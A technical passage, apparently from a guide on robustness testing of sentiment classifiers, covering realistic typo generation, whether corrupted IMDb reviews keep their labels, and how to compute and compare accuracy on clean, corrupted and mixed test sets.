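A classifier of finished reviews mostly receives the mistakes that writers overlook, so misspelling lists are the better model of its input. A search box that responds to each keystroke also receives the mistakes that people are about to fix. However, a misspelling list contains each misspelling once, no matter how often people make it, so its proportions may differ from those in running text.

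Where errors occur within a word also varies between sources. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) reports that typos become more likely towards the end of a string, and that many wrong letters come from neighbouring keys or similar sounds. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) finds that typos are unevenly distributed in online marketplace searches too. A builder who wants realistic typos should therefore take the statistics from the kind of writing the classifier will receive.

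*Correcting the Autocorrect* builds an error generator from such statistics, using 39,171 pairs of misspelled and correct words from Twitter. For each letter, the program estimates the chance of a substitution by dividing the number of times people replaced that letter by the number of times it occurred. It picks the replacement in proportion to how often people typed each wrong letter in its place. The program estimates similar probabilities for insertions, deletions, repeated letters and swaps, then goes through a clean text letter by letter and adds errors at random according to these probabilities.

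Shah and de Melo, who wrote the program, applied it to IMDb reviews and then ran every misspelled word through a spelling checker. When the checker gave several suggestions, they used the highest-ranked wrong one. The result resembles the bad autocorrection in IMDb-C, except that the process starts from a plausible typo.

They set the error rate per letter, and the share of damaged words came out much higher:

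| Letters damaged | IMDb words damaged |
|---|---|
| 3.75% | 15.75% |
| 7.5% | 27.27% |
| 15% | 42.07% |

If errors hit letters independently at rate p, a word of L letters has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. At p = 3.75%, that is 14% for a four-letter word and 17% for a five-letter word, in line with the first row. At p = 15%, the probabilities are 48% and 56%, clearly above the last row. The spelling checker may account for some of the shortfall, because the program accepted its suggestion whenever it offered only one, which must sometimes have restored the original word.

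The same formula gives a rough idea of a realistic severity. In two large online typing tests, volunteers who copied out sentences left about 1.2% of characters wrong on computer keyboards and 2.3% on phones. At those rates, about 6% and 11% of five-letter words would contain an error. An IMDb-C severity of 0.1 is therefore close to the word error rate of hurried typing on a phone. People who write reviews can take more time, so their error rate may well be lower.

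### Do realistic typos change the score?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared realistic typos with uniform ones directly. Their program, MulTypo, works from keyboard layouts in 12 languages. It makes one typo at a time:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one.
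2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, and the weights rise from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
3. It picks an operation: an insertion in 15.25% of cases, and a replacement, deletion or swap in 28.25% each.

The program replaces a character only with one from the key immediately to its left or right. It swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands, because such errors occur when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written as digits or words.

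At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard. In English, people judged an average of 10.00 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of the simpler program's. In Arabic the simpler program did slightly better, with 6.60 against 6.00, though the difference was not statistically significant. The instructions weaken this evidence slightly because they gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural ones, and only MulTypo takes the keyboard into account.

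Zhao and colleagues then tested a language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on both kinds of typo and on real ones. The real typos came from WikiTypo, which Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi collected from Wikipedia's edit history for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025). The table shows average scores across the tested languages for two of the five tasks. One is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is solving school mathematics problems.

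| Typo rate | Task | Uniform | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Inference | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 |
| 10% | Mathematics | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 |
| 40% | Inference | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| 40% | Mathematics | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |

On inference, a classification task like sentiment, the three methods differ by less than two points at either typo rate. On mathematics, they differ by almost 17 points at the higher rate. If sentiment classifiers behave as the model did on inference, modelling the keyboard makes the measurement only slightly more accurate, and the typo rate matters far more. This may not hold for a small classifier with a word-based tokeniser, since the evidence comes from one language model.

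In Zhao and colleagues' tests across five tasks and three typo rates, the model scored higher with MulTypo than with uniform typos or WikiTypo in 12 of 15 comparisons. These results don't support their conclusion that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two. MulTypo seems to be milder than the real errors it is meant to imitate. In mathematics, this may be partly because it leaves numbers unchanged.

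WikiTypo also has limits. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles and kept pairs of removed and added words that were one edit apart, which gave 9,370 pairs in English. Because Levenshtein distance counts a swap of adjacent letters as two edits, this rule excludes misspellings such as "theif". It also lets in changes that aren't typo fixes, such as grammar corrections. The collection is a dictionary, so it can only corrupt words that have an entry.

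To make noisy test sets, they replaced up to 20% of the words in a text, with a maximum of four. In practice, the errors amounted to 14% of the words in the English inference data. The maximum would matter much more for IMDb, where four words are less than 2% of an average review. The documentation of *Augmentex*, another corruption program, has an example with the same problem. It sets the share of damaged characters to 30% and the maximum number of edits to five. A review of 1,000 characters would have 0.5% of its characters damaged, so reporting 30% would overstate the damage by a factor of 60.

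### Scanned pages

Text from scanned documents contains different errors. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns pictures of pages into text, confuses letters that look alike and splits or joins words, whatever their position on a keyboard. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, imitated such errors in 10,000 titles and abstracts of medical papers to test a spelling corrector. The chance that their program damages a word t is

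P(error | t) = 0.15 × |t|^(−0.5),

where |t| is the number of letters. For a four-letter word this is 0.15 / 2 = 7.5%, and for a nine-letter word it is 0.15 / 3 = 5%. Half of the errors are substitutions, a quarter are deletions and a quarter are insertions.

The formula corrupts long words less often than short ones, the reverse of MulTypo's rule. Independent misreadings would also hit long words more often than short ones. If a scanner misread 1% of letters, it would damage about 4% of four-letter words and 9% of nine-letter words. In medical text, long words such as "remdesivir" are often the informative ones, so the formula may understate the harm.

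In the experiment, the corruption only slightly lowered the score of a simple classifier that used word frequencies to sort the abstracts into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. The classifier's macro-F1, the average across the three topics of a score that reflects both missed items and false alarms, fell from 0.7732 to 0.7654. Hassan and colleagues say that the formula doesn't reproduce every error that real software makes, such as words merged by a page's layout or text garbled in tables. They also ran a language model, BioBERT, on 103 abstracts with real extraction errors, and correcting the text made little or no difference to its score. With so few abstracts, a difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

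WildNLP imitates OCR errors more directly, by replacing characters according to a dictionary of confusions, and users can supply their own dictionary. Someone with a few hundred scanned pages and the correct text could count the scanner's errors and put them in the dictionary. The toolkit can also add or remove spaces, change punctuation, drop articles, turn digits into words and insert misspellings from a Wikipedia list. It has 11 kinds of corruption, which users can apply one after another, and includes code for preparing the IMDb reviews. Chaining mixes the errors, as IMDb-C does, so running each kind separately first is worthwhile.

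### Matching the design to the question

| Question about the deployed classifier | Suitable design | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Can it handle phone text after autocorrection? | Wrong real words, as in IMDb-C or *Correcting the Autocorrect* | Edits that reverse a review's meaning |
| Can it handle hurried typing that nobody has corrected? | Keyboard-aware letter edits, as in MulTypo | A typo rate far above that of real users |
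| Can it handle the misspellings that remain in finished text? | Observed pairs of errors and corrections, as in WikiTypo | Kinds of error that the collection leaves out |
| Can it handle scanned documents? | Confusions and split words counted on the scanner in use | Formulas that nobody has checked against real scans |
| Which of several models does best on the same damaged text? | Fixed files with separate operations, as in FineWeb10B-C | Differences that already exist on clean text |
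| How fast does accuracy fall as errors become more common? | Fresh generation at several severities, with several seeds | Limits on the number of edits in long texts |
| Does this classifier depend on a few words? | Edits to the words that LIME ranks highest | Test sets that differ between classifiers |

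## Checking that corrupted reviews keep their labels

Corrupted reviews keep their original labels, so accuracy on them is a fair measure only if the text still expresses the original opinion. If an edit turns a complaint into praise, a classifier that correctly labels the review positive is marked wrong. If an edit removes the opinion, no label is correct and the text gives the classifier no basis for choosing one.

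### How the operators can change a review's sentiment

The invented examples below follow the rules of IMDb-C's four operators. In each one, the changed word is the one that matters most.

| Operator | Original | Corrupted | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | The jokes are bad. | The jokes are bzd. | Still clear |
| Typo or bad autocorrection | The acting is bad. | The acting is had. | Lost |
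| Typo or bad autocorrection | A good film. | A food film. | Lost |
| Bad autocorrection | It never gets funny. | It even gets funny. | Reversed |
| Bad autocompletion | The ending is terrible. | The ending is terrific. | Reversed |
| Bad synonym | The acting is terrific. | The acting is terrifying. | Reversed |

Typos are the least likely to change a review's label, since most of the 75 possible one-letter substitutions in "bad" produce non-words that a reader can correct. The other operators produce real words, which make the original harder to recover. Words with opposite meanings can have similar spellings, and WordNet lists "terrifying" as a synonym of "terrific". Replacing a negation such as "never" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

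A long review is more likely than a single sentence to keep its overall sentiment after corruption. Suppose a changed opinion word has a 10% chance of reversing in sentiment and otherwise becomes neutral. At severity 0.5, a sentence with one opinion word, as in many SST-2 reviews, would be reversed 5% of the time and left without any sentiment 45% of the time. In an IMDb review with seven opinion words that all agree, reversed words would outnumber intact ones only 1.2% of the time and tie with them another 3.6%. At severity 0.1, the single sentence would still be reversed 1% of the time, but the long review would be reversed only a few times in a million.

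Some real reviews are nearly balanced between praise and complaint, and in others the verdict comes in one sentence at the end. Even so, label changes are probably less common in IMDb-C than in tests on single sentences.

### How wrong labels affect the score

Let q be the share of reviews whose sentiment has flipped, and let a be the probability that a classifier is right about the sentiment the text now expresses. With two classes, the classifier can match the original label in two ways:

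- The sentiment has not flipped, and the classifier is right about it. This happens in a(1 − q) of cases.
- The sentiment has flipped, and the classifier is wrong about the new one, so it gives the old label by mistake. This happens in (1 − a)q of cases.

Its measured accuracy is therefore a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, or a − (2a − 1)q. A perfect classifier has a = 1 and scores 1 − q, which is 95% if 5% of labels have flipped. At the same flip rate, a classifier with a = 0.9 scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. It appears to have lost four points even though it classifies the corrupted text as accurately as the original.

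Reviews that have lost their sentiment also lower the score. A classifier that guesses will match half of their labels on average, so two such reviews lower the score as much as one flipped review. If u is the share of these reviews, the formula works with q + u/2 in place of q.

Flipped labels also shrink the gap between two classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2q. At q = 0.05, a true gap of ten points becomes nine. Flipped labels can also make the worse classifier score higher. Suppose a second classifier also gets 90% of the original reviews right but gives the same answers after the edits. It scores 90% on the corrupted set, four points more than the classifier that responded to the changes.

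Wrong labels are also much more common among a classifier's apparent errors than in the whole set. In the example with q = 0.05 and a = 0.9, the classifier's measured error rate is 14%, and 4.5 points of that come from flipped reviews that it classified correctly. Someone who checked only the errors would find a wrong label in 32% of them, more than six times the 5% rate in the whole set.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy drop on IMDb-C could come from label changes. The transformer in the library's README scores 87% on clean reviews and 81% at severity 0.1. For label changes alone to cause that drop, the correct label would have to change for about 8% of the reviews (0.06/0.74). That is unlikely when nine words in ten are intact, so most of the drop probably has another cause.

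Accuracy at severity 1 is 64%. By the same calculation, corruption would have to flip the sentiment of 31% of reviews, or remove it from 62%, to account for that score. This is much more plausible when the program tries to change every word. If it happened, 64% might be close to the best score any reader could achieve. Human readers could settle the question, but the README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, gives accuracies only for a model, and nobody appears to have published a human check of IMDb-C's labels.

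### Human judgements of random corruption

The closest evidence comes from Moradi and Samwald's *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021). They randomly edited texts from five tasks, including film reviews and questions, and asked 20 people to compare the edited versions with the originals.

Each person first judged 30 texts with mild edits: changes to letters, repeated words, wrong verb tenses, and singular verbs in place of plural ones. On average, 94% of these texts were understandable and kept their meaning. Each person then judged 20 texts with deleted words, WordNet synonyms, added or removed negations, or a changed word order. Of these, 39% still made sense and matched their label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

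The first result suggests that IMDb-C's typos rarely change a label, at least when a text contains only a few. The second is harder to apply because IMDb-C uses only one of the four harsher edits, synonyms, and Moradi and Samwald don't report a separate figure for synonyms. Their negation edits were meant to change the meaning. Many of their texts were also short questions, where losing one word can matter a great deal. But their participants could see the original, which may have helped them understand damaged text.

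In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found far less damage in benchmarks made up mostly of questions. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit. For typos, merged words, split words and deleted stopwords (very common words such as "the"), three experts also judged 35 samples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information.

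One reason for the difference is probably that deleting stopwords leaves the informative words in place, while Moradi and Samwald deleted words of any kind. The result may not carry over to sentiment, because many stopword lists include "not". The samples were also small. Even if the experts found no problem in 35 samples of one combination, the true rate of problems could be as high as 8%.

### Human judgements of adversarial edits

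Most studies in which people judge altered text concern adversarial edits. An attack can change a classifier's answer by changing the review's actual sentiment, so wrong labels should be more common in adversarial examples than in randomly corrupted text with the same number of edits.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran the largest of these studies, with 378 participants. They used nine attacks on reviews of at most 50 words from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Each participant labelled five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones, without seeing two versions of the same review. Participants' answers matched the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews.

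It would be wrong to conclude that 28% of the altered reviews had flipped, since people also disagreed with 11% of the original labels. If readers are equally good at judging both kinds of text, the formula gives

q = (0.8878 − 0.7186) / (2 × 0.8878 − 1) ≈ 0.22.

The same drop would occur if no review flipped and 44% lost their sentiment. The questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative", so the answers can't distinguish reviews that flipped from reviews that lost their sentiment.

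The type of edit made a large difference. Participants gave the expected label to 87.5% of the reviews altered by one attack but only 55.4% of those altered by BAE, which is close to guessing. BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, so it can replace "gripping" with "dull", which fits a film review equally well. Within the range tested, the share of words changed had no clear effect on whether people gave the expected label. Reviews corrupted at low severity can therefore still have incorrect labels if the edits change important words.

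Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, report a higher rate of wrong labels. They had three people judge each of 500 altered texts, including film and restaurant reviews, and found that the correct label had changed in 44% of them. But they drew all 500 from cases that a classifier had apparently got wrong, where changed labels are overrepresented. The 44% figure is therefore a useful warning for anyone studying a classifier's errors, but a poor estimate of the rate in a whole test set.

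*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that typos obscure a text's label less than replaced words do. Five people labelled each altered text, and the paper reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On SST-2 sentences, kappa was 0.50 for an attack that uses typos and between 0.20 and 0.24 for three that replace whole words. If the answers are evenly split between two classes, two annotators agree on about 75% of the typo sentences and 60 to 62% of the others.

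Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their claim that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead people. Automatic filters removed most of the rejected examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words, neither of which shows that a label is wrong. Of the examples that reached the annotators, 30 to 40% failed because too few annotators agreed, and 20 to 30% because the label had changed.

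### Meaning and label are different questions

Several studies have tested whether edits preserve a text's meaning, which is a stricter test than whether they preserve its label. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet without checking the context, much as IMDb-C does. Crowdworkers rated whether replacements preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated 21 of 100 replacements above 5 when they saw only the two words, and 13 of another 100 when they saw the surrounding text. Hauser and colleagues explain that a WordNet synonym is often related to the original word in a way that doesn't fit the sentence.

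They then estimated how often a whole text keeps its meaning. If each replacement preserves the meaning with probability p, a text with i replacements keeps its meaning with probability pⁱ. By this calculation, only about 4% of successful attacks by another program, TextFooler, preserve the meaning. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave the expected label to 85.9% of the reviews TextFooler had altered. The two studies used different texts, but the large gap suggests that replacements can change a review's meaning in several places and still leave it clearly positive or negative.

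The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 out of 5, and 3.41 on IMDb reviews. The researchers warn that people give higher ratings when asked whether two texts are "similar", because the texts share most of their words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had asked two judges about similarity.

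Fluency ratings don't show whether a corrupted review keeps its label either. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for altering test sets, reports how plausible and grammatical three native speakers found its texts. If a corruption changed "The ending is terrible" to "The ending is terrific", the new sentence would rate well on both counts even though its sentiment had reversed.

### Human accuracy as a ceiling

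Human accuracy on the corrupted reviews shows how much of a classifier's drop in accuracy is avoidable. The transformer in the README scores 75% at severity 0.5. If people score 95% on the same reviews, the classifier is missing a lot of sentiment that is still in the text, whereas a human score of 78% would mean it has almost no room to improve.

Human accuracy can serve as a ceiling for classifiers only if people are scored against the original labels. Wang and colleagues report a human accuracy of 87% on their final SST-2 sentences, but they compared one annotator's answer with the majority's, which measures agreement among people. They had also removed every sentence on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed, so the figure could hardly fall below 80%.

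A classifier can also exceed human accuracy on corrupted text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) cite earlier experiments in which people found many texts hard or impossible to label after a program had removed whole classes of words. When they removed every noun from MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to about 72.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. They attribute the remaining accuracy mainly to shortcuts, such as negation words that often appear in contradictions, and found no link between it and whether a model had seen the text in training.

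A sentiment classifier might also use shortcuts. For example, it could have learned that reviews mentioning a film's length in minutes are usually negative, and this clue might survive corruption when the opinion words do not. Human accuracy measures only how well people can read the sentiment in the text, so a classifier that scores above it is probably using something else.

*Noise-Response Calibration* describes a test in which a language model judges increasingly corrupted reviews and should become less accurate as the text loses information. By that standard, a classifier whose accuracy never fell would be suspicious, even though it would look perfectly robust on IMDb-C. Measuring human accuracy at each severity would show how large a fall to expect.

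### A procedure for checking the labels

The following check would suit IMDb-C or a similar test set:

1. Choose 400 reviews at random, half positive and half negative, without looking at any classifier's answers. Prepare a clean version and one for each severity in the results.
2. Test the annotators on clean reviews first. Wang and colleagues required at least 85% correct on a batch of 20.
3. Have at least three people label each version as "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". They should not see the original review or its label, and nobody should get two versions of the same review.
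4. Report Fleiss' kappa for each severity, along with the share of "cannot tell" answers.
5. Compute human accuracy against the original labels, counting "cannot tell" as half right. Report it beside the classifier's accuracy on the same 400 reviews.
6. Where most annotators disagree with the label, compare the corrupted review with its original. This separates flipped sentiment from labels that were wrong from the start.

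An estimate that 5% of reviews have flipped has a margin of error of about two percentage points with 400 reviews and about four with 100. Moradi and Samwald needed roughly a minute to check each text. At that speed, three annotators who each check all 400 reviews would need 20 hours in total for each severity.

Removing the reviews that fail the check would make the remaining labels more reliable, but it would also make the test easier, because the most heavily corrupted reviews are the most likely to fail. Benchmark makers should therefore report accuracy on both the full sample and the reviews that passed.

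## Computing accuracy on clean, corrupted and mixed test sets

Accuracy on corrupted reviews is easy to compute when the reviews have kept their labels. Problems arise when researchers combine several accuracies into one score, compare scores that differ partly by chance, or mix corrupted reviews with clean ones before computing accuracy.

### Summarising accuracy over several severities

The corrupted-text README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists one transformer's accuracy on clean text, 87%, and at six corruption severities. The mean of the six is 72.5%, 14.5 percentage points below clean accuracy. The model therefore retains 72.5/87 = 0.83 of its clean accuracy on average.

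That share makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because guessing scores 50% on balanced classes. A classifier that had lost all information about sentiment would still keep 50/87, or 0.57, of its clean accuracy. Subtracting 50 points from both accuracies corrects for this. If C is clean accuracy and K is corrupted accuracy, the share retained above guessing is (K − 50)/(C − 50). For the six-severity mean, it is 22.5/37 = 0.61.

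| Severity | Accuracy | Share retained | Share retained above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 72.5% | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The choice of measure can decide which of two classifiers looks more robust. Suppose corruption lowers classifier A from 95% to 80% and classifier B from 80% to 66%. B loses fewer points, 14 against 15, but A keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 0.84 against 0.83. If only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing is counted, A keeps 0.67 and B keeps 0.53. But A makes four times as many errors on the corrupted text as on the clean text, while B makes only 1.7 times as many. Readers can calculate all of these measures from the clean and corrupted accuracies, but they can't recover the accuracies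 from any one measure.

The mean also depends on which severities go into it. Those in the README are 0.2 apart, except for the last two, 0.9 and 1, so an ordinary mean gives extra weight to the heaviest corruption. Other choices are just as defensible:

| What the average covers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All six listed severities | 72.5% |
| The five evenly spaced ones, 0.1 to 0.9 | 74.2% |
| The three lightest, 0.1 to 0.5 | 78.0% |
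| The whole range from 0 to 1, with straight lines between the points | 74.4% |

The same classifier can therefore score anywhere from 72.5% to 78%, and the definition of IMDb-C gives no reason to prefer any of the four figures. For text typed hurriedly on a phone, the accuracy at severity 0.1 is more useful than all four, because that severity is closest to the rate of typing errors in such text.

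### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C avoids the problem of uneven steps because its severities are fixed. Its main score, mean corruption error, is relative to AlexNet, the reference model. If E(c, s) is a classifier's error rate for corruption type c at severity s and A(c, s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)],

and mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. A classifier that makes exactly as many errors as AlexNet on every type scores 100%, and lower is better.

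On IMDb-C, the README's transformer has error rates of 19, 22, 25, 29, 34 and 36%, which add up to 165. Relative corruption error divides this sum by the same sum for a reference model, but nobody has agreed on a reference model. If the transformer were its own reference, its relative error would be 100% by definition.

*Noisy Text Data* shows how much the choice of reference affects the numbers. It reports F1 scores for four language models on IMDb reviews at noise levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20%. F1 combines the share of a model's "positive" answers that are right with the share of positive reviews it finds. F1 is usually close to accuracy when the classes are balanced, so the table uses 1 − F1 as an error rate.

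| Model | Clean F1 | Sum of 1 − F1 over four noise levels | Score with BERT as reference | Score with ALBERT as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.947 | 0.459 | 83% | 69% |
| XLNet | 0.948 | 0.495 | 90% | 75% |
| BERT | 0.938 | 0.551 | 100% | 83% |
| ALBERT | 0.935 | 0.664 | 121% | 100% |

RoBERTa scores 83% against one reference and 69% against the other, so the score can't be interpreted without knowing the reference. The models rank the same in both columns because each column divides every model's sum by the same number. With a single mixed corruption, as in IMDb-C, using a reference model only changes the scale.

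A reference can change the order once there are several corruption types. Users could run IMDb-C's operators separately by changing their weights. Suppose they did this for typos and synonyms and got the following error rates:

| | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 15% | 30% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 24% |
| Reference 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Reference 2 | 40% | 30% |

Against reference 1, A scores (15/20 + 30/40)/2 = 75% and B scores 80%, so A does better. Against reference 2, A scores 69% and B scores 65%, so B does better. Reference 2 makes many errors on typos, as a classifier with a word-based tokeniser might, and dividing by its high error rate makes A's advantage on typos count for less. ImageNet-C's scores depend on AlexNet's weaknesses in the same way, but everyone uses AlexNet as the reference.

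### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the reviews that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If accuracy is a on n independent reviews, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At 75% accuracy on 25,000 reviews, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/25,000) = 0.0027, so the interval is 75% plus or minus about 0.5 points. It widens quickly on smaller test sets:

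| Reviews tested | 95% margin at 75% accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | ±0.5 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 |
| 400 | ±4.2 |
| 100 | ±8.5 |

The README rounds each accuracy to the nearest percentage point, so each figure may be off by up to half a point in either direction. This roughly doubles the margin of error on the full test set. Publishing the number of correct answers would avoid this rounding error.

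Averaging over six severities narrows the confidence interval less than testing on 150,000 different reviews would, because the six test sets are versions of the same 25,000 reviews. A review that is hard to classify at severity 0.3 will probably be hard at 0.5 too, so the six results are far from independent. Clean and corrupted scores are related in the same way, so the margin of error for the drop between them depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. These counts can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone.

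Reviews of the same film are not fully independent either, and the IMDb dataset has up to 30 per film. With m reviews of every film and a correlation of r between the classifier's errors on them, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If m were 30 and r were 0.01, the margin of error would be about 14% wider, or 0.6 points instead of 0.5. This hardly matters for the whole test set, but it could matter for a test on 1,000 reviews of only 34 films.

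### Training runs and corruption seeds

The confidence interval describes one trained classifier. Retraining the same design on the same reviews produces different weights and a different accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation. This is why Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models per dataset.

Suppose five training runs of one design score 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77% on the full corrupted set. The mean is 75% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the design's average accuracy is about plus or minus 2 points, four times the sampling margin for a single model. A researcher who says that one design is more robust than another needs to account for this variation, but a company testing its finished classifier can ignore it because it will deploy that one set of weights.

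The published accuracies from those 100 runs are averages, given without their spread. But Weiss and Tonella offer the trained models for download in *simple-tip*, the documentation for their experiments, so other researchers could measure the spread.

The corruption seed is a separate source of variation, since changing the seed changes which words are damaged. Let pᵢ be the probability, over all possible seeds, that a given classifier gets review i right. If the program damages each review independently, the variance between seeds of accuracy on the full test set is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all n reviews, divided by n². This variance is at most a(1 − a)/n, where a is the average of the pᵢ, and it reaches that limit only if all the pᵢ are equal.

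Suppose 60% of reviews are always classified correctly, 10% never are, and the other 30% are classified correctly half of the time. Average accuracy is 75%, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. With 25,000 reviews, the standard deviation between seeds is √(0.075/25,000), or 0.17 points, so 95% of seeds would give an accuracy within about 0.35 points of the average. With 1,000 reviews, they would be within 1.7 points.

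The ordinary confidence interval already covers both a new choice of reviews and new errors in them, so it needs no second margin for the seed. But the calculation fails if many reviews share the same random choice. For example, if a program picked one replacement for "great" and used it throughout the test set, that choice would affect thousands of reviews. Running three or four seeds on one trained model is a quick way to check for this.

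*Noisy Text Data* reports an irregular result for ALBERT. The model's F1 falls from 0.865 to 0.782 as noise rises from 10% to 15%, then only to 0.781 at 20%. The other three models lose between 2.9 and 3.7 points from 15% to 20%. With 25,000 test reviews, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. An unusual training run or a mistake in the table is more likely, and repeated runs would show which.

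### How mixed test sets hide the loss

Papers on choosing which inputs to label often measure accuracy on a mixed test set, made of clean and shifted inputs. This suits their purpose, because a deployed classifier receives both kinds, and a selection method has to find the errors among them. It is a poor way to report robustness. If w is the clean share, mixed accuracy is

M = wC + (1 − w)K.

When a test set is half clean and half corrupted, the drop from clean to mixed accuracy is only half the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. Classifiers that differ in robustness can also get the same mixed score. One with 90% clean and 70% corrupted accuracy scores 80%, and so does one with 82% and 78%.

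If a fraction w of a mixed test set is clean, the accuracy on its corrupted inputs is K = (M − wC)/(1 − w), where M is the accuracy on the whole set and C is the accuracy on the clean inputs. For equal halves, K = 2M − C. For the IMDb-C results of Weiss and Tonella, this gives 2 × 80.28 − 83.72 = 76.84%, a loss of 6.9 points. They don't state the proportions outright, but they describe the shifted set as the clean inputs plus harder ones. They also retrain on 20% of the clean set or 10% of the shifted set to get equal numbers of inputs, so the shifted set must be twice as large as the clean set, which makes half of it clean.

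The effect is larger for the clothing pictures. Accuracy falls 18 points, from 90.15% on the clean set to 72.17% on the mixture, but on the corrupted pictures alone it would be 54.19%, a loss of 36 points.

For Zhang and colleagues' results, the same formula gives an accuracy on corrupted reviews of 2 × 74.99 − 87.57 = 62.41%, which is 25.2 points below the clean accuracy. Their mixed set keeps the total at 25,000 reviews, so it can include only half of the clean ones. Li and colleagues build their adversarial sets in a similar way, from a random half of the natural inputs and half of the adversarial ones. The difference in accuracy between a random half of the clean reviews and the full clean set has a standard deviation of 0.21 points here, so accuracy on the corrupted half should be 62.4% plus or minus 0.4 points, provided the mixture really is half clean and half corrupted.

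Neither paper gives a severity, so the README's curve is the only guide to how heavily the reviews were corrupted. The smaller loss falls between severities 0.1 and 0.3 on that curve. Zhang and colleagues say only that their corrupted and adversarial sets use "multiple attack methods and severity levels", but no mixture of severities on the curve could produce a loss of more than 23 points.

Separate scores are also more useful than a single mixed score because readers can use them to estimate accuracy for their own mix of clean and corrupted text. For example, if a classifier scores 87% on clean reviews and 75% at severity 0.5, its expected accuracy on a service where one review in 20 is corrupted at that severity is 0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 75% = 86.4%.

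### One classifier under four kinds of shift

Zhang and colleagues tested the same type of transformer on four shifted versions of IMDb. IMDb-Customer adds product reviews, and IMDb-label has 80% positive and 20% negative reviews. The researchers say all their shifted sets are half clean and half shifted. The last column applies 2M − C to the three sets where that description is clear.

| Test set | Kind of shift | Published accuracy | Implied accuracy on the shifted half |
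|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | None | 87.57% | – |
| IMDb-label | Label shift | 88.02% | – |
| IMDb-Customer | Natural shift | 78.90% | 70.23% |
| IMDb-C | Corruption | 74.99% | 62.41% |
| IMDb-Adv | Adversarial | 42.89% | −1.79% |

In these figures, the transformer's accuracy falls by about 17 points on product reviews and 25 on corrupted text, and rises slightly when the class proportions change. This order isn't a general ranking of the four kinds of shift, because at a lower corruption severity, accuracy would have been higher on corrupted text than on product reviews.

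The small gain under label shift reflects a difference in accuracy between the two classes. If the classifier's accuracy is p on positive reviews and q on negative reviews, moving from a 50/50 set to one that is 80% positive changes overall accuracy by 0.3(p − q). A gain of 0.45 points therefore means that the classifier is 1.5 points more accurate on positive reviews, if the whole set has the 80/20 mix. But a 25,000-review set with that mix needs 20,000 positive reviews, and the IMDb test set has only 12,500. IMDb-label must therefore repeat some reviews or take some from elsewhere, such as the training set. Repeated reviews would widen the confidence interval, and training reviews would raise the score.

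### An impossible accuracy

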